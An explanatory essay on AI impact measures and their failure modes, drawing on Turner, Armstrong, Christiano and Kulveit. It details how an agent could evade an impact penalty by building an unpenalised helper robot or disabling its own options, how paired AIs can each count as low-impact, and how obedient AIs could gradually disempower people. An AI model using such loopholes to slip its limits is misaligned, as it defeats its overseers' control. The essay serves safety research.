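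Individual limits can also fail when the agents' effects combine instead of adding up. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a deliberate case in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each is judged only by what would happen if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and little would change. Both therefore count as low-impact, even though together they save the planet. The same arrangement could also let two AIs cause serious harm while each counts as low-impact.

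### Imitation and competition

Limits strict enough to control thousands of copies might leave each copy unable to do anything that people can't do for themselves. One of Turner's readers made a similar argument about the version of AUP that penalises an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. Most of the steps in making a paperclip earn no reward. Designers could reward intermediate steps, such as moving an arm towards the wire, but only if they recognise those steps as useful. Nobody would reward the early stages of building a clever new machine whose purpose was not yet clear. The agent would end up doing whatever a person thought best, so the reader asked what it could do that an imitation of a person couldn't.

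Turner answered that he didn't see human mimicry as "a particularly relevant baseline". He was discussing what to compare the agent's performance with, so he wasn't judging human-based limits. He wanted an agent that uses the resources it has but is penalised heavily for gaining more. He compared it to a walker who starts at 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Such a walker could find routes that nobody else had thought of. The agent would also take unrewarded steps, because it maximises its total reward over time. But Turner conceded that his formula didn't capture this idea, since it penalises the agent for moving towards its goal, and he doubted that any simple formula would.

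A human-sized limit would use people's behaviour to set the range of impact an AI is allowed to have. Within that range, an AI could still outperform people by working faster, making fewer mistakes or finding a better plan with the same impact. The inbox AI, for example, could sort messages all night without exceeding an impact of 0.12. The limit is a bigger obstacle when the benefit is a large change in what people can do, as with a new vaccine.

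Turner expected even ideal AUP agents to be uncompetitive at many tasks, though not at more limited ones such as construction, putting apples on plates or perhaps answering questions. He accepted that impact measures impose an "alignment tax", meaning a steep loss of performance in return for safety, and that competition would tempt people to cut corners. One of his reasons for pessimism about his field was that the first person to set the penalty too low, or to drop it, could undo everyone else's caution.

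*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pressure on companies, where those that insist on strict human oversight are likely to lose ground to those that hand control to AI systems. A law that applied the limit to everyone would remove much of the pressure, as a speed limit does for delivery firms, but only within the countries that enforced it. A company could also be tempted to choose unusually influential people as its human baseline.

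### Building a second agent

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* with Levinstein, later found a way for an agent to become powerful by proxy without raising its own score. In his simplest example, from *Appendix*, a robot earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that let a robot teleport anywhere, which amounts to great power in this world. To stop the robot from using them, the designers choose a single auxiliary goal of reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to.

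The robot starts two moves from the nearest device. Moving closer would make the red button easier to reach, and moving away would make it harder, so either would incur a penalty. The measure works so far if the penalty is heavy enough, because the robot then zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a device, and presses the blue button without ever gaining the power to teleport.

Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. It does so without changing its own distance from a device, so it incurs no penalty. It then stands still, which AUP's usual comparison never penalises. The second robot walks to a device, teleports to the blue button and earns the reward for the first. The second robot only has to leave the first's ability to reach the red button unchanged, which it can do because it is now powerful enough to help or hinder the first by exactly the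 right amount. The first robot benefits from this plan if building the second takes at least three fewer turns than walking to the button.

A carpenter could do something similar by founding a company whose manager ignores his orders. If the company bought all the timber in the county, the carpenter's own ability to build things might not change.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong traces the problem to measuring impact by what the agent could do in future. An agent can lower its measured impact by restricting its own future actions, even without a helper. In one example, a robot has to keep away from a red button because being nearby would make the button too easy to press. If the robot can first disable its ability to turn, it can walk straight past the button because it could no longer press it.

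Turner called this the main open problem in impact measurement. Measuring the agent's ability to reach its own goal was partly meant to solve it, but Armstrong found a way around that measure too. The agent programs the helper it is building so that finishing it on time or a turn late is equally good for the agent. No single turn of building then counts as a gain.

Raising or lowering the limit can't help, because a plan that scores 0 passes any limit, but changing the measure might. Armstrong concluded that a helper doesn't defeat a penalty that is independent of the agent's own ability, provided the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted. That favours measuring what everyone else can achieve, as the inbox company did. But the same comparison gave an agent a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, so using it to deal with helpers would reintroduce that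 fault.

Designers could instead restrict the AI to plans that people commonly make, which should rarely include secretly building a powerful helper. This restriction was safer before people began delegating their work to AI agents, because a record of office life in 2026 would contain many plans that begin by starting another agent.

Armstrong worked out his examples on paper, in worlds he designed for the purpose, and real agents need not behave this way. With many auxiliary goals, a helper would also have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong answers that he found these loopholes himself, and that a capable agent with more actions to choose from could probably find others.

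### Losing influence without a sudden disaster

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether bad futures involve more impact than good ones. He wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements on dangerous technologies, improve institutions and build better-aligned AI, all of which would greatly change what people can achieve. He thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one. AI would make the world change faster and faster, people would have to rely on it to get anything done, and they would lose the ability to choose their future. They might see the danger but feel unable to stop, because they wouldn't trust others to stop too.

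Turner replied that a limit would still keep each agent from pushing the world far in any direction, and would keep people from being surprised by how capable a single agent had become. This could slow things down. He added that a good measure would keep the joint effect of several agents within the sum of their budgets. That condition would rule out the asteroid trick, but 100,000 human-sized budgets still add up to a great deal of impact.

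Kulveit and colleagues, who develop the gradual scenario in detail, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Governments depend on taxpayers and on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems replace people as workers, officials and soldiers, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI ever seeks power. This argument is based on incentives and history, and nobody has measured how quickly this would happen.

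A limit on each AI's impact could miss the harm that many AIs do together. Suppose a government can carry out an unlawful order only if all 20 officials in a department cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses, which protects citizens from the order, is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. The government replaces the officials one at a time with AIs that do the same work but always obey. The first replacement lowers the chance of a refusal by about 0.01 and the last by 0.10, so every replacement passes a limit of 0.12, but together they lower it from 0.88 to zero.

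Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this leave out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process down. For example, the remaining officials might strike after the fifth replacement, or voters might remove the government. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička, however, expects people's reactions to set off serious conflict, possibly before very advanced AI arrives.

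People would be better able to resist if somebody were measuring the loss. In the department, that means comparing the citizens' protection with its level when all 20 officials were people, not with its level just before the latest replacement. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on estimating how much influence people have lost. Such an estimate could support a limit on the department as a whole. If the government had agreed to allow a total loss of no more than 0.20, that limit would have stopped the replacements at the ninth, when the citizens' protection had fallen by 0.19.
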